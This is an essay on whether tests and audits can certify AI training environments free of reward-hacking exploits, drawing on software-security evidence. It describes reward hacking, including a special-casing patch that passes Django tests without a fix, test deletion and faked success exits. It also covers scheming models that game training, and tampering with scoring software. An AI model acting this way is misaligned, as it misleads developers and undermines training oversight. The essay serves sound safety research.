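# Why testing cannot establish the absence of exploits: what software security implies for AI training environments

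## Training environments, exploits and what a certificate would claim

A training environment consists of a task, a place to act and a rule that assigns reward. AI developers use them for reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, the rule scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Researchers call the model in this role the policy because it chooses the actions. The verifier is the program or second model that checks the policy's work and assigns the reward. For programming tasks, the verifier is usually a test suite, a set of small programs that run the policy's code and compare the results with the right ones. Gui points out in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) that this kind of training scales because it needs no human judgment.

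When a verifier is wrong, the policy may be able to earn the reward without doing the intended task. A way to do this is called an exploit, and earning reward through one is called reward hacking. An environment counts as hackable once someone has shown that at least one exploit works in it. A developer about to spend heavily on training would like an advance certificate, which is a statement made before training begins that an environment has no exploits, or none of a stated kind. It is unclear whether anyone can truthfully issue one. Software security has dealt with a closely related problem for decades, as programs that passed their tests and reviews turned out years later to contain serious flaws.

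### One coding environment, step by step

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. One of its tasks is to fix a command in Django, a framework for building websites. The command opens a session with a project's database, but it did not pass on the certificate and key files that some databases require to verify a user's identity.

To turn a report like this into an environment, the builders start with the code as it was just before the project's programmers fixed the bug. Gui describes the usual components: a snapshot of that code (the base commit), the text of the bug report, and tests that fail on the snapshot and pass once the fix is in. The policy has no access to the programmers' own fix, which researchers call the gold patch.

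The policy works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that holds the project's code. In careful set-ups the sandbox has no network connection, so the policy cannot download the published fix. In the loop that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, the policy issues commands one at a time, reading the output of each, until it submits. It cannot see the tests while it works. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for building environments out of existing source code, keeps the verifier outside the sandbox and adds it only at grading. Hiding the tests, according to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), prevents the policy from tailoring its code to them and means it has to work out for itself what to check. That project also tests behaviour that should stay the same, and a single breakage there sets the whole reward to zero.

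In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, the environment then grades the final state of the code by uploading the tests, running them, and returning 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same all-or-nothing reward for programming puzzles, with an isolated sandbox used only for grading. A program that crashes or runs out of time receives no reward.

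The reward now has to change the policy. A common method collects several attempts at the same task and scores each one against the group. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) gives the formula for this score, the "advantage" of attempt *i*:

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / (σ + ε)

R_i is the reward of the attempt, R̄ the group's average reward, σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. Suppose the policy tries the Django task eight times and passes twice. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets roughly +1.73 and each failing one roughly −0.58. If all eight attempts had passed or all eight had failed, every advantage would be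 zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. *Rufus-Air* drops such groups.

### A patch that fits the test

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests of tasks like this one without solving the problem. For the Django task, the model wrote a patch that sets the certificate variables only for the literal file names in the test. The patch passes the test, but a user whose certificate file has any other name still gets the old failure.

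Suppose one of the two passing attempts in the group of eight is that special-case patch and the other is a real fix. Both earn a reward of 1 and get +1.73. The formula has no term that distinguishes them, so the update pushes the policy toward both.

Rajan's attacker could see the tests, which a policy in training should not be able to do. Hiding the tests makes special-casing harder but doesn't rule it out. Bug reports often include a worked example, tests often check that example, and a policy with thousands of attempts can find by chance a narrow patch that passes. Rajan also found special-casing in data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. One patch in that data skips only the exact path that the test checks. Special-casing is only the simplest kind of exploit. Gui lists others, such as deleting the tests or quitting early with a status code that signals success, and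 notes that a badly prepared repository can still contain its later history, including the finished fix.

### What an exploit-free environment would buy

Reward hacking is bad in itself, and Rajan cites evidence that models which learn it in production coding environments go on to misbehave more broadly. A less obvious reason to want exploit-free environments is that exploits can affect which kinds of model training favours.

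*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines training-gaming as the behavior of a model that understands the process that trains it and deliberately aims at the reward, like an engineer who works for good performance reviews rather than for good widgets. Such a model might want reward for its own sake or as a means to gain power later. Carlsmith calls models with the second motive schemers. For example, a schemer might try to score well so that training modifies it less and it keeps its goals until it has more freedom to pursue them. In 2023 Carlsmith knew of no schemer that had arisen naturally. A later essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, mentions one partial case, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which schemed rarely and only in certain contexts.

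A model that uses exploits can outscore an equally skilled model that doesn't. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of tasks properly, and 10% of tasks are hackable, regardless of difficulty. The model that doesn't use exploits scores 60%. The other model, if it finds every exploit, also gets the reward on the hackable tasks it can't solve, which are a tenth of the remaining 40%, so it scores 64%. With a solve rate *p* and a hackable share *h*, the gap is *h*(1 − *p*), so it is widest where the tasks are hard.

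Whether a four-point difference matters depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, the degree to which training tolerates less than the highest available reward. Training with little slack strongly favors whichever model scores best, but when there is a lot of slack, other influences may outweigh small differences in reward.

Ajeya Cotra had earlier extended the worry to the computers used to determine the reward, in Cold Takes' *Appendices* to an essay on AI takeover. A model might edit the record of its actions before human evaluators see it, or change the scoring software so that a thumbs-down is recorded as a thumbs-up. Cotra thought this more speculative than taking advantage of the evaluators' biases. But the reward from even an exploratory attempt would immediately strengthen whatever inclination had led to it.

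Without exploits, *h* is zero, both models score 60%, and reward does not favour the gamer. This tie makes an exploit-free environment attractive, but Carlsmith's report supports it only under a condition. He calls a goal "max reward" if pursuing it tracks reward very closely on the inputs the model sees in training. Reward itself is such a goal. So is the "specified goal", but only because he defines it as the thing the process rewards. In a hackable environment, the process rewards passing the tests, while the developers wanted a working fix. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent, for which a wish to pass the correct test cases does not maximise reward if passing erroneous ones is also rewarded. The gamer and the model that does the intended task therefore tie only where no other behaviour gets more reward than doing the intended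 task.

A tie removes an advantage but leaves schemers among the top scorers, so something other than reward then decides which model training produces. Carlsmith considers several possible factors. One is that a schemer has to do extra thinking, because it must work out that its long-term goal calls for good performance now and keep checking whether it is time to defect. This takes computation, which may lower its reward after all. The counting argument, by contrast, favors schemers. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while few goals lead a model to do well in training without it, so a process that picked at random among high scorers would mostly pick schemers. Carlsmith doubts that training picks at random, but he gives some weight to a looser version of the argument. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for capable, goal-directed models that understand their situation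 and are trained with standard methods.

A model with a slightly wrong goal can also score as well as a model with the intended one. If every gold object in training is a coin, a model that seeks any gold object gets exactly the same score as a model that seeks only gold coins, whether or not the environment has exploits.

### What the certificate would say

The argument calls for a universal claim: no reachable behaviour earns reward without doing the task. In symbols, for every behaviour *b* that the policy could produce in the environment,

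R(b) = 1 ⇒ T(b) = 1

where R(b) is the verifier's reward and T(b) is 1 if the behaviour does the intended task and 0 if it doesn't. One counterexample refutes the claim, and the special-casing patch is a counterexample for the Django environment.

Developers can usually say only that they looked for exploits and found none. This claim covers the behaviours the searchers tried, normally a tiny part of what the policy could do, so it can be true of an environment with many exploits. How informative it is depends on who searched, with what tools and for how long.

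The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a serious search for exploits. Before training on office work such as reports and spreadsheets, the developers had two kinds of attacker test the tasks. White-box attackers had the grading rules and tried to earn credit without achieving the goal, while black-box attackers saw only what the policy would see. One judge then checked the results against the rules, another checked whether they served the professional purpose, and a disagreement between the judges marked the task as suspect. The developers also ran an integrity judge during training and removed tasks whenever a credible shortcut turned up. This continued monitoring would have been unnecessary with proof that the tasks had no exploits, but it is sensible when a search has only failed to find any.

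The universal claim is also hard to state, because "reachable" depends on the policy, which changes as it learns. An exploit that the policy never tries has no effect on training, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that this is why many current models finish training without learning certain hacks. But anyone certifying an environment on this basis would have to predict what the policy will be able to find after months of improvement, and Rajan found that a stronger attacker breaks more tasks.

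"Doing the task" has no formal definition either. Rajan substitutes a criterion that a computer can check, counting a patch as an exploit if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the gold patch. Some differences, such as those in formatting or ordering, are harmless, so someone has to separate them from the real exploits.

The certificate would rule out reward for work that doesn't complete the task, but it wouldn't rule out tests that reject correct work. If the tests accept just one of several correct fixes, a model that studies the verifier can still outscore a model that only fixes the bug, even when there is no exploit. The certificate alone therefore wouldn't guarantee that the two models tie.

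Skalse, Howe and colleagues set a precedent for stating the matter as a logical claim. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, they call a stand-in reward "ungameable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They show that ungameability is a very strong condition, and that ignoring fine distinctions between roughly equivalent outcomes usually fails to achieve it. Their definition differs from the certificate's claim because it concerns how two rewards change together across whole policies, but it suggests how demanding a guarantee of this general kind is.

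### The vocabulary of software security, and four views

The equivalent claim in software would be that a program has no vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break a security property, such as the rule that only an account's owner can read its messages. In software security, an exploit is a way to use a vulnerability.

Defenders search for vulnerabilities in several ways. An audit is a deliberate search by people, tools or models, with a limited budget. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes and other failures. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws.

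There are four views of what this effort can establish. The most sceptical, expressed in a dictum of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is that clean tests and audits never show the absence of flaws. Statisticians of software reliability answer that testing can still bound the remaining risk, provided that the tests resemble later use. Many security practitioners believe that persistently finding and fixing flaws can leave few behind. Specialists in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, hold that a program must be designed to be free of flaws and proved to be so.

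## The view that clean tests and audits never show absence

One failing test proves that a program has a flaw, but even a million passing tests prove only that it handled those inputs correctly. It may still fail on inputs nobody tried. For the same reason, a thousand failed attempts to cheat would not have justified the advance certificate for the Django environment, though one special-casing patch was enough to rule it out.

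### Dijkstra's multiplier

The usual slogan for this view comes from Dijkstra (1970), who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" He presented it as a corollary of an argument about a piece of hardware.

Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers (whole numbers up to about 134 million). He asked how anyone could know that the circuit was correct. A tester could in principle try all 2^54 possible multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion, but each one took some tens of microseconds, so the full set would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users still needed every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would ask for.

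Testers therefore can only check a sample, which can miss whole classes of critical cases. Suppose the circuit fails only when both numbers are among the ten largest it accepts. There are 100 such pairs out of 18 quadrillion, so a tester who tries a million random pairs has about a six in a billion chance of hitting one. The fault hardly matters to ordinary users, but an attacker who knows about it can enter one of those pairs deliberately.

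In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, written in July 1970, Dijkstra criticized programmers who excused a failure as a very special case. He contrasted this with mathematics, where everyone accepts that one counterexample disproves a conjecture.

He also pointed out that larger programs are less likely to be correct. If a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like p^N. If 1,000 parts are each 99.9% likely to be correct and fail independently, the whole program has about a 37% chance of being correct. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who trains on 1,000 environments and wants none of them to have an exploit.

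*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on Dijkstra's line, mentions two exceptions to the dictum. Tests show the absence of bugs for the inputs they cover, and if a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all. At the speed of Dijkstra's machine, testing a circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers, with 65,536 possible pairs, would take only a second or two. Faster hardware makes it practical to test larger circuits this way. At a billion multiplications a second, a single processor could now check the 27-bit circuit in about 208 days, and a thousand processors could do it in five hours. But the same thousand processors would need about 10^19 years to check a 64-bit circuit.

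The exception could cover a small part of a verifier, such as a function that compares two single characters, but not everything a policy might submit. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments) can produce 10^500 different 100-token patches.

People often use Dijkstra's dictum to claim more than his argument supports. The argument concerns black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Dijkstra concluded that people should use a program's internal structure to reason that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. Auditors do look inside the program, so his argument alone doesn't settle whether a clean audit can show the absence of exploits. Sceptics also need evidence about what audits and other searches miss in practice.

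### How long flaws stay hidden

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the browsers Firefox and Chromium, and the encryption library OpenSSL. They wanted to know each vulnerability's lifetime, the time from the code change that introduced the flaw to the change that fixed it.

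The date of the fix is on record, but the date of introduction usually isn't. To estimate it, they took the lines that each fix removed, along with the lines around any important additions, and used a standard tool to look up when someone had last changed each of them. This usually turned up several earlier changes. Their estimate is the average of the dates of these changes, weighted by how many times the tool pointed to each:

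d = Σ bᵢdᵢ / Σ bᵢ

Here dᵢ is the date of change *i*, and bᵢ is the number of times the tool pointed to it. If three lines date from January 2010 and one from January 2014, the estimate is January 2011.

They validated the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities for which security teams and other researchers had already identified by hand the code change that introduced the flaw. The true lifetimes averaged 1,248 days, and the method overestimated this average by 117 days. It is not accurate enough for individual flaws, since a single estimate could easily be wrong by two or three years. It is good enough for averages, because the errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out. The average of 100 vulnerabilities had a margin of error of about 176 days.

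The researchers obtained lifetimes for 5,436 of the 5,914 vulnerabilities. They could not obtain the rest, partly because the method works only on fixes to C and C++ code. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years. It was about two years for Chromium, about seven for OpenSSL, and almost nine for tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Within a project, the researchers found no significant link between a flaw's type and how long it lasted.

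The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. Under this law, the share of flaws that outlast a time *t* is

P(L > t) = e^(−t/m)

where L is the lifetime and m the mean. The fit is very good up to about 4,200 days, which covers 94% of the data. The formula gives the following shares for three different means:

| Time since introduction | Mean of 2 years (about Chromium's) | Mean of 4 years (all projects) | Mean of 7 years (about OpenSSL's) |
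|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 year | 61% | 78% | 87% |
| 4 years | 14% | 37% | 56% |
| 10 years | 1% | 8% | 24% |

With a four-year mean lifetime, 78% of flaws are still there after a year and 37% after four years. The one-month row is the most relevant to an advance certificate, which a developer has to issue before training starts. A month of scrutiny at the intensity these projects received would leave 98% of such flaws in place, though a developer could search much harder.

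An exponential law is also memoryless. If a flaw has gone unnoticed for five years, the expected wait until someone fixes it is still four years, the same as on the day a programmer introduced it. Formally, P(L > s + t | L > s) = e^(−t/m), which does not depend on s.

A clean record is still some evidence that a program lacks a flaw. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a program contains one flaw of this kind, and that if the flaw exists, there is a 78% chance that nobody fixes it in the first year. After a clean year, the probability of the flaw falls to about 44%. If the 78% chance holds each year, the probability falls to about 27% after four clean years. Software reliability statisticians build on this kind of reasoning. The sceptic can accept it and still point out that the probability falls slowly and never reaches zero.

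These figures cover only flaws that somebody eventually found, so they probably understate how long flaws last. The data include a flaw introduced in 2015 and fixed in 2016 but omit one from 2015 that nobody has noticed yet. A recorded lifetime also can't exceed the age of the code. In the hand-checked set, the researchers had to leave out Linux flaws older than the kernel's current change history, and these would have been among the oldest.

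But many bugs never get an entry in the public catalogue, often because someone fixes them before the next release, and including them would lower the average. It is hard to say which bias is larger, so four years is best read as the typical lifetime of a flaw that escaped early detection and was found later.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also checked whether modern fuzzing had shortened these lifetimes. Fuzzers became common in open-source projects around 2016 and are especially good at finding errors in how a program uses memory. The researchers expected the average lifetime of memory flaws in Linux to rise at first, as fuzzers dug up old bugs, and then to fall considerably. They saw neither effect, and the lifetimes of memory flaws followed about the same trend as those of other flaws through 2020.

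One reason may be that a program can still have flaws after it has been fuzzed. One researcher reported a batch of flaws in Linux's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019, and two other researchers found more with a different technique. But the result doesn't show that fuzzing fails. Syzkaller, the main Linux fuzzer, had led to more than 3,000 fixes, most of which never entered the catalogue and so could not affect the average.

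### The 27-year-old crash in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that an AI model from their company, Anthropic, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Anyone who could exchange ordinary internet traffic with an OpenBSD machine could use the flaw to crash it repeatedly.

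The flaw was in the code that tracks which data has arrived. When one computer sends numbered bytes to another, the receiver can acknowledge bytes 1–10 and 15–20, and the sender then records a "hole" at 11–14. With each new acknowledgement, OpenBSD deletes any filled holes and, if another gap has appeared, adds a new hole to the end of its list. The code checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start.

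This was normally harmless. It became dangerous only if one acknowledgement deleted the last remaining hole and also added a new one, because the program would then try to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed. For that to happen, the range had to start at or below the hole but above every byte acknowledged so far. These conditions seem contradictory, but OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, which works only when they are less than about two billion apart. If an attacker chose a start roughly that far away, both comparisons gave the wrong result, so the program treated both conditions as true and the machine crashed.

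Genuine traffic always stays within the safe distance, so ordinary use could never have revealed this flaw, and 27 years without a crash from it were no evidence that it was absent.

The search took about a thousand runs of the model, cost less than $20,000 in total, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues say, that figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The total is a better guide to what such a search costs. Even a large search offers limited assurance about a flaw this hard to find. If each run has a one in a thousand chance of finding it, a thousand independent runs will miss it 37% of the time.

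The same model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video library that people have fuzzed so heavily that there are whole research papers on how to do it. The flaw appears only when a video frame consists of 65,536 separate slices, and real video uses a handful. Carlini and colleagues didn't consider it critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. A reviewer could have correctly declared that code safe in 2009, a year before it became vulnerable.

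### What reviewers miss

Flaws could last a long time simply because nobody was looking for them. In an experiment with planted or known flaws, the researchers know that people are looking and how many flaws there are to find.

Edmundson and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2013. They hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. Two of the types let an attacker make a visitor's browser do something the visitor didn't intend, and the third type let an attacker slip commands into the application's database. None of the 30 found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that the reviewers differed partly in how readily they reported a flaw.

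None of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws. If each reviewer had had an 80% chance of spotting any given flaw, independently of the others, about one in five would have found all seven, and the chance of none doing so would have been less than one in a thousand. So either the typical detection rate was well below 80%, or at least one of the flaws was much harder to spot than the rest.

The result doesn't transfer directly to professional audits, because the reviewers were hired developers rather than security specialists, and they worked alone. A team can combine what its members find, but this helps only to the extent that they miss different things. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites Edmundson's work for the point that it may take several reviewers to find one vulnerability, which makes manual review expensive.

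Braz and colleagues studied one reason reviewers might all miss the same thing. They asked 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, to review a code change that contained security flaws. Some received no special instructions, while others were told that the researchers were interested in security. The second group was eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in that change.

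That is a very large effect for one sentence of instruction. "An experienced engineer reviewed this code and found no problems" can describe two very different searches, so anyone reading a clean report needs to know what the reviewers were looking for.

### Reviewed, fuzzed and still broken

The sceptic's best single case is NSS, a cryptography library whose developers made a serious effort to secure it. NSS comes from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and is used partly to check digital signatures, which confirm who issued a certificate or signed a message. In 2021 Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities, discovered that an overlong signature would overwrite memory.

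Ormandy (2021) explains that NSS copied each signature into a 2,048-byte buffer without checking whether it would fit. The code did compare the signature's length with the length the key called for, but an attacker also supplies the key. The extra bytes could overwrite the addresses of functions that the program was about to call, a classic way to take control of it. Ormandy could trigger a crash with three short commands.

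The faulty code dated from 2003 and, as with FFmpeg, became exploitable only after a reorganisation, in 2012. In 2017 programmers added support for another type of signature and repeated the mistake.

Ormandy judged that "the vendor did everything right." Mozilla had a strong security team, bug bounties, an extensive test suite and its own fuzzers. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously fuzzes open-source projects, also covered NSS, and the Chrome team, which used the library until 2015, had separate tests and fuzzers for it. Mozilla also made nightly builds with a tool that detects this kind of memory error when an input triggers it, but no input ever triggered this flaw.

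Ormandy traces this to the way the fuzzers worked. They tested each component of NSS separately. One generated many unusual keys and certificates to test the component that reads them. Some of these might have exposed the flaw if the fuzzer had used them to verify a signature, but it discarded them. Other fuzzers did reach the faulty code, but always with the same certificates, whose signatures were too small to trigger the flaw. The fuzzers also limited each input to 10,000 bytes, although NSS had no such limit and errors of this kind tend to occur at extreme sizes.

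Testers often measure coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all the NSS fuzzers, and the total showed that they ran the vulnerable code extensively. This hid the fact that no single fuzzer both reached that code and varied the length of the signature. Dijkstra's point applies here because running a line of code shows only what it does with the values it received.

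Another tool, Coverity, checks code for mistakes without running it. It had monitored NSS since 2008 and apparently missed the flaw too. Ormandy calls the flaw a simple missing check that should have been easy to find, and he doesn't explain why the tool failed. He found the flaw while trying out a new kind of fuzzer, but thought even a basic one could have found it earlier.

The damage was smaller than it might have been. According to the advisory in Openwall (2021), Firefox was not vulnerable, but other programs that used NSS to verify signatures, such as those on signed email, probably were. Ormandy partly credits the design of a separate validation library that Firefox uses, but says this may have been luck.

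Ormandy recommends that Mozilla connect its fuzzers properly, but he could diagnose the problem only because he already knew about the bug. Before that, the coverage figures looked good and the fuzzers reported no failures in this code, just as they would have if it had been correct.

### Audited contracts that lost the money

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold large sums of money. Their developers commonly pay outside firms to audit the code before launch, which is close to buying an advance certificate that the code is safe. An attacker who finds a mistake can often take the money within minutes.

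Trail of Bits' *246 Findings From our Smart Contract Audits* (2019) concludes that even extensive hand-written tests probably offer weak protection, or none, against the flaws that an expert auditor can find. The firm sells audits, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its own record also shows that expert audits have limits. Blockworks' *Latest DeFi exploits show audits are no guarantee* describes two projects that attackers drained in November 2023. One was Raft Finance, where a bug let an attacker create unlimited amounts of its currency. Raft's developers said that Trail of Bits and Hats Finance had both audited the contracts without detecting the vulnerabilities involved. The other was the exchange KyberSwap, which had also been through more than one audit.

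These cases show that two audits can miss the same fatal flaw. Good figures on how often this happens are scarce. Halborn, a blockchain security company, reports in *Breaking Down the Top 100 DeFi Hacks* (2025) that only 20% of the hacked projects had been audited. We can't tell from this figure how well audits work unless we also know what share of all projects are audited. If that share is 20%, audited projects are hacked just as often as the others, but if it is 80%, they are hacked only a sixteenth as often. Halborn also attributes 47% of the losses to compromised accounts, which an audit of the contract's code would not normally prevent.

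### Are the famous failures a fair sample?

The cases above are famous because they are surprising, and nobody writes a post-mortem about an audited library that turned out to be fine. They may therefore be weak evidence about ordinary audited software. Trail of Bits made a similar complaint about smart contracts, where most discussion concerns a small number of highly visible exploits.

Bruce Schneier and David Lie raise this objection against Anthropic's results in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They call the published finds a "highlight reel" and say that outsiders can't judge them without knowing how often the model flagged code that was actually correct. They also report that a security company, Aisle, reproduced many of the finds with smaller public models. To the extent that this is right, the new model was less special than it seemed. It doesn't help those who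 trusted the earlier clean record, though, since it would mean that cheaper tools could have exposed some of these flaws too. (Reproducing a find is also easier than making it, because one knows that there is something to find.)

How much the objection matters depends on what the sceptic is claiming. If the claim is that passing every test and audit doesn't prove a program free of flaws, then it doesn't matter how the cases were selected, because one genuine counterexample is enough, however hard it was to find. False alarms elsewhere don't make the OpenBSD flaw any less real. Certifying in advance that a program has no exploits because its tests were clean relies on the inference that these cases refute.

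Selection bias seriously weakens the stronger claim that code which passes its audits usually has flaws anyway. Famous cases can't show how often this happens. The lifetime data are better, because Alexopoulos and colleagues included every flaw they could trace in the projects they studied. But they studied only projects with at least 100 catalogued vulnerabilities, and their data necessarily omit flaws that nobody has found. Edmundson's experiment avoids both problems, but it covers only one small application.

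In tests described in Anthropic's report, Carlini and colleagues ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data comes in, in roughly a thousand projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection. They chose the projects because they were in that collection, not because anyone had found something spectacular in them. Two earlier models each produced crashes in the mildest category in 150 to 175 cases, and neither took full control of a program. The new model produced 595 crashes in the two mildest categories and took full control of ten programs that already had every available security fix.

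This comes to a crash at roughly 8% of the entry points and complete control of about 1% of the projects. Neither number is the true rate of serious flaws, because the crashes may often have been harmless and one quick run per entry point will have missed some flaws. They suggest that a strong attacker could not easily break most of this software in a single attempt. But for the ten programs that the new model took over, the earlier models' failure to do so reflected their own limits more than the security of the code.

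## The view that testing can bound the remaining risk

The sceptic argues that testing can't provide certainty, but most engineering does without it. Aircraft engines sometimes fail, and passengers still fly because engineers have measured how rarely this happens. Statisticians who study software reliability want to treat programs the same way. A developer who can't show that an environment has no exploits may still be able to show that the policy will hit an exploit in fewer than 1 in 100,000 attempts, which is enough for some purposes.

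### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on each test with the same probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that n tests in a row all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a strange coincidence, so statisticians conventionally rule out every value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

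Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 1% after 300 clean tests and at one in a million after three million.

The bound holds only if the tester draws the tests from the same distribution as later use. Repeats of one test don't count as independent evidence. The tester also has to notice failures. If a reviewer recognises only half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

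Even when the bound is valid, a program that passed all n tests can still be likely to fail in use. If its true failure rate is 3/n, the highest the bound allows, it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in its next n uses. The bound is therefore reassuring only when the developer has run many more tests than the program will have uses.

### A million years of flight tests

Aviation faced this problem in the 1980s. Strigini (2025) recalls that Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers relay the pilot's commands, were promoted as having a one-in-a-billion probability of catastrophic failure per flight. This figure was a requirement, and the statistician Bev Littlewood started asking how the makers had established that the aircraft met it.

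Testing cannot confirm a very low failure rate in any practical amount of time. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years. One failure is also too little data for a good decision. A test that rarely rejects a good system and rarely accepts one ten times worse needs three failures, or 342 years on 10,000 copies. Testing for a period with no failures takes just as long, since the rule of three calls for 3 × 10^10 failure-free hours.

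Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made a similar case with Bayesian statistics. Suppose a tester starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate, treating all values as equally likely, and then sees t hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

If s equals t, this is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure give even odds of another thousand. Getting much better odds for a billion hours requires either far more than a billion hours of testing or strong evidence of another kind.

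Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts, one of which is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of bug removal. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take the majority output. If three versions fail independently, each once in 10,000 hours, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A developer who adds a second verifier and multiplies the two error rates is also assuming that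 the errors are independent.

Testing is still useful, though these results limit what anyone can claim from it. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but not at a level low enough for avionics. Strigini likewise observes that an outlandish claim may become provable if it is made more modest.

Running enough tests has also become more feasible since 1993. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly, then set it aside because flight software handles ten or more inputs a second and tests of it took about as long as real use. Fuzzing is much faster. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. At ten inputs a second, the aviation standard allows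 about 2.8 failures per 10^15 inputs. The rule of three then requires about 1.1 × 10^15 tests without a failure, which OSS-Fuzz's machines could have run in 108 days if each test had been as quick as one of their own. It would be harder to make the inputs resemble real flights and to check that every response was correct.

### Testing as the discovery of species

The rule of three uses only the number of clean tests. Two campaigns of a million clean tests get the same bound, even if one has reached no new code since its first hour and the other still reaches new code every few seconds. Most testers would have more trust in the program tested by the first campaign.

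Böhme applied statistical methods from ecology to software testing. Biologists who sample insects in a rainforest know they have missed some species, and they use these methods to estimate how many. In Böhme's analogy, each test input is an insect, and its species is whatever the tester records about it, such as the path it takes through the code. A bug is another species, usually a rare one.

The central estimate comes from wartime codebreaking. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains that German naval operators chose three-letter sequences from a book as part of the key for their Enigma cipher machines, and picked some far more often than others. Alan Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a sequence he had not seen before. With his assistant I. J. Good, he arrived at

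probability of something new ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of messages and f₁ is the number of sequences seen exactly once, known as singletons. In The Fuzzing Book's simulation, 2,000 messages contain 1,009 different sequences, 802 of them singletons. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore 802/2,000, or 0.401. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a new sequence.

The messages already seen can be used to estimate how often new sequences will appear. A message's sequence is missing from the other 1,999 messages exactly when it is a singleton. There are 802 singletons among the 2,000 messages, and each would have been a new sequence if it had come last. The next message should therefore have about a 40% chance of containing a new sequence.

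For software, the quantity of interest is the residual risk, the probability that the next test, drawn in the same way as the earlier ones, reveals a flaw not yet seen. Nobody can count singletons among bugs when no test has found a bug. But a tester can count singletons among pieces of code, and Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out why this gives a bound:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

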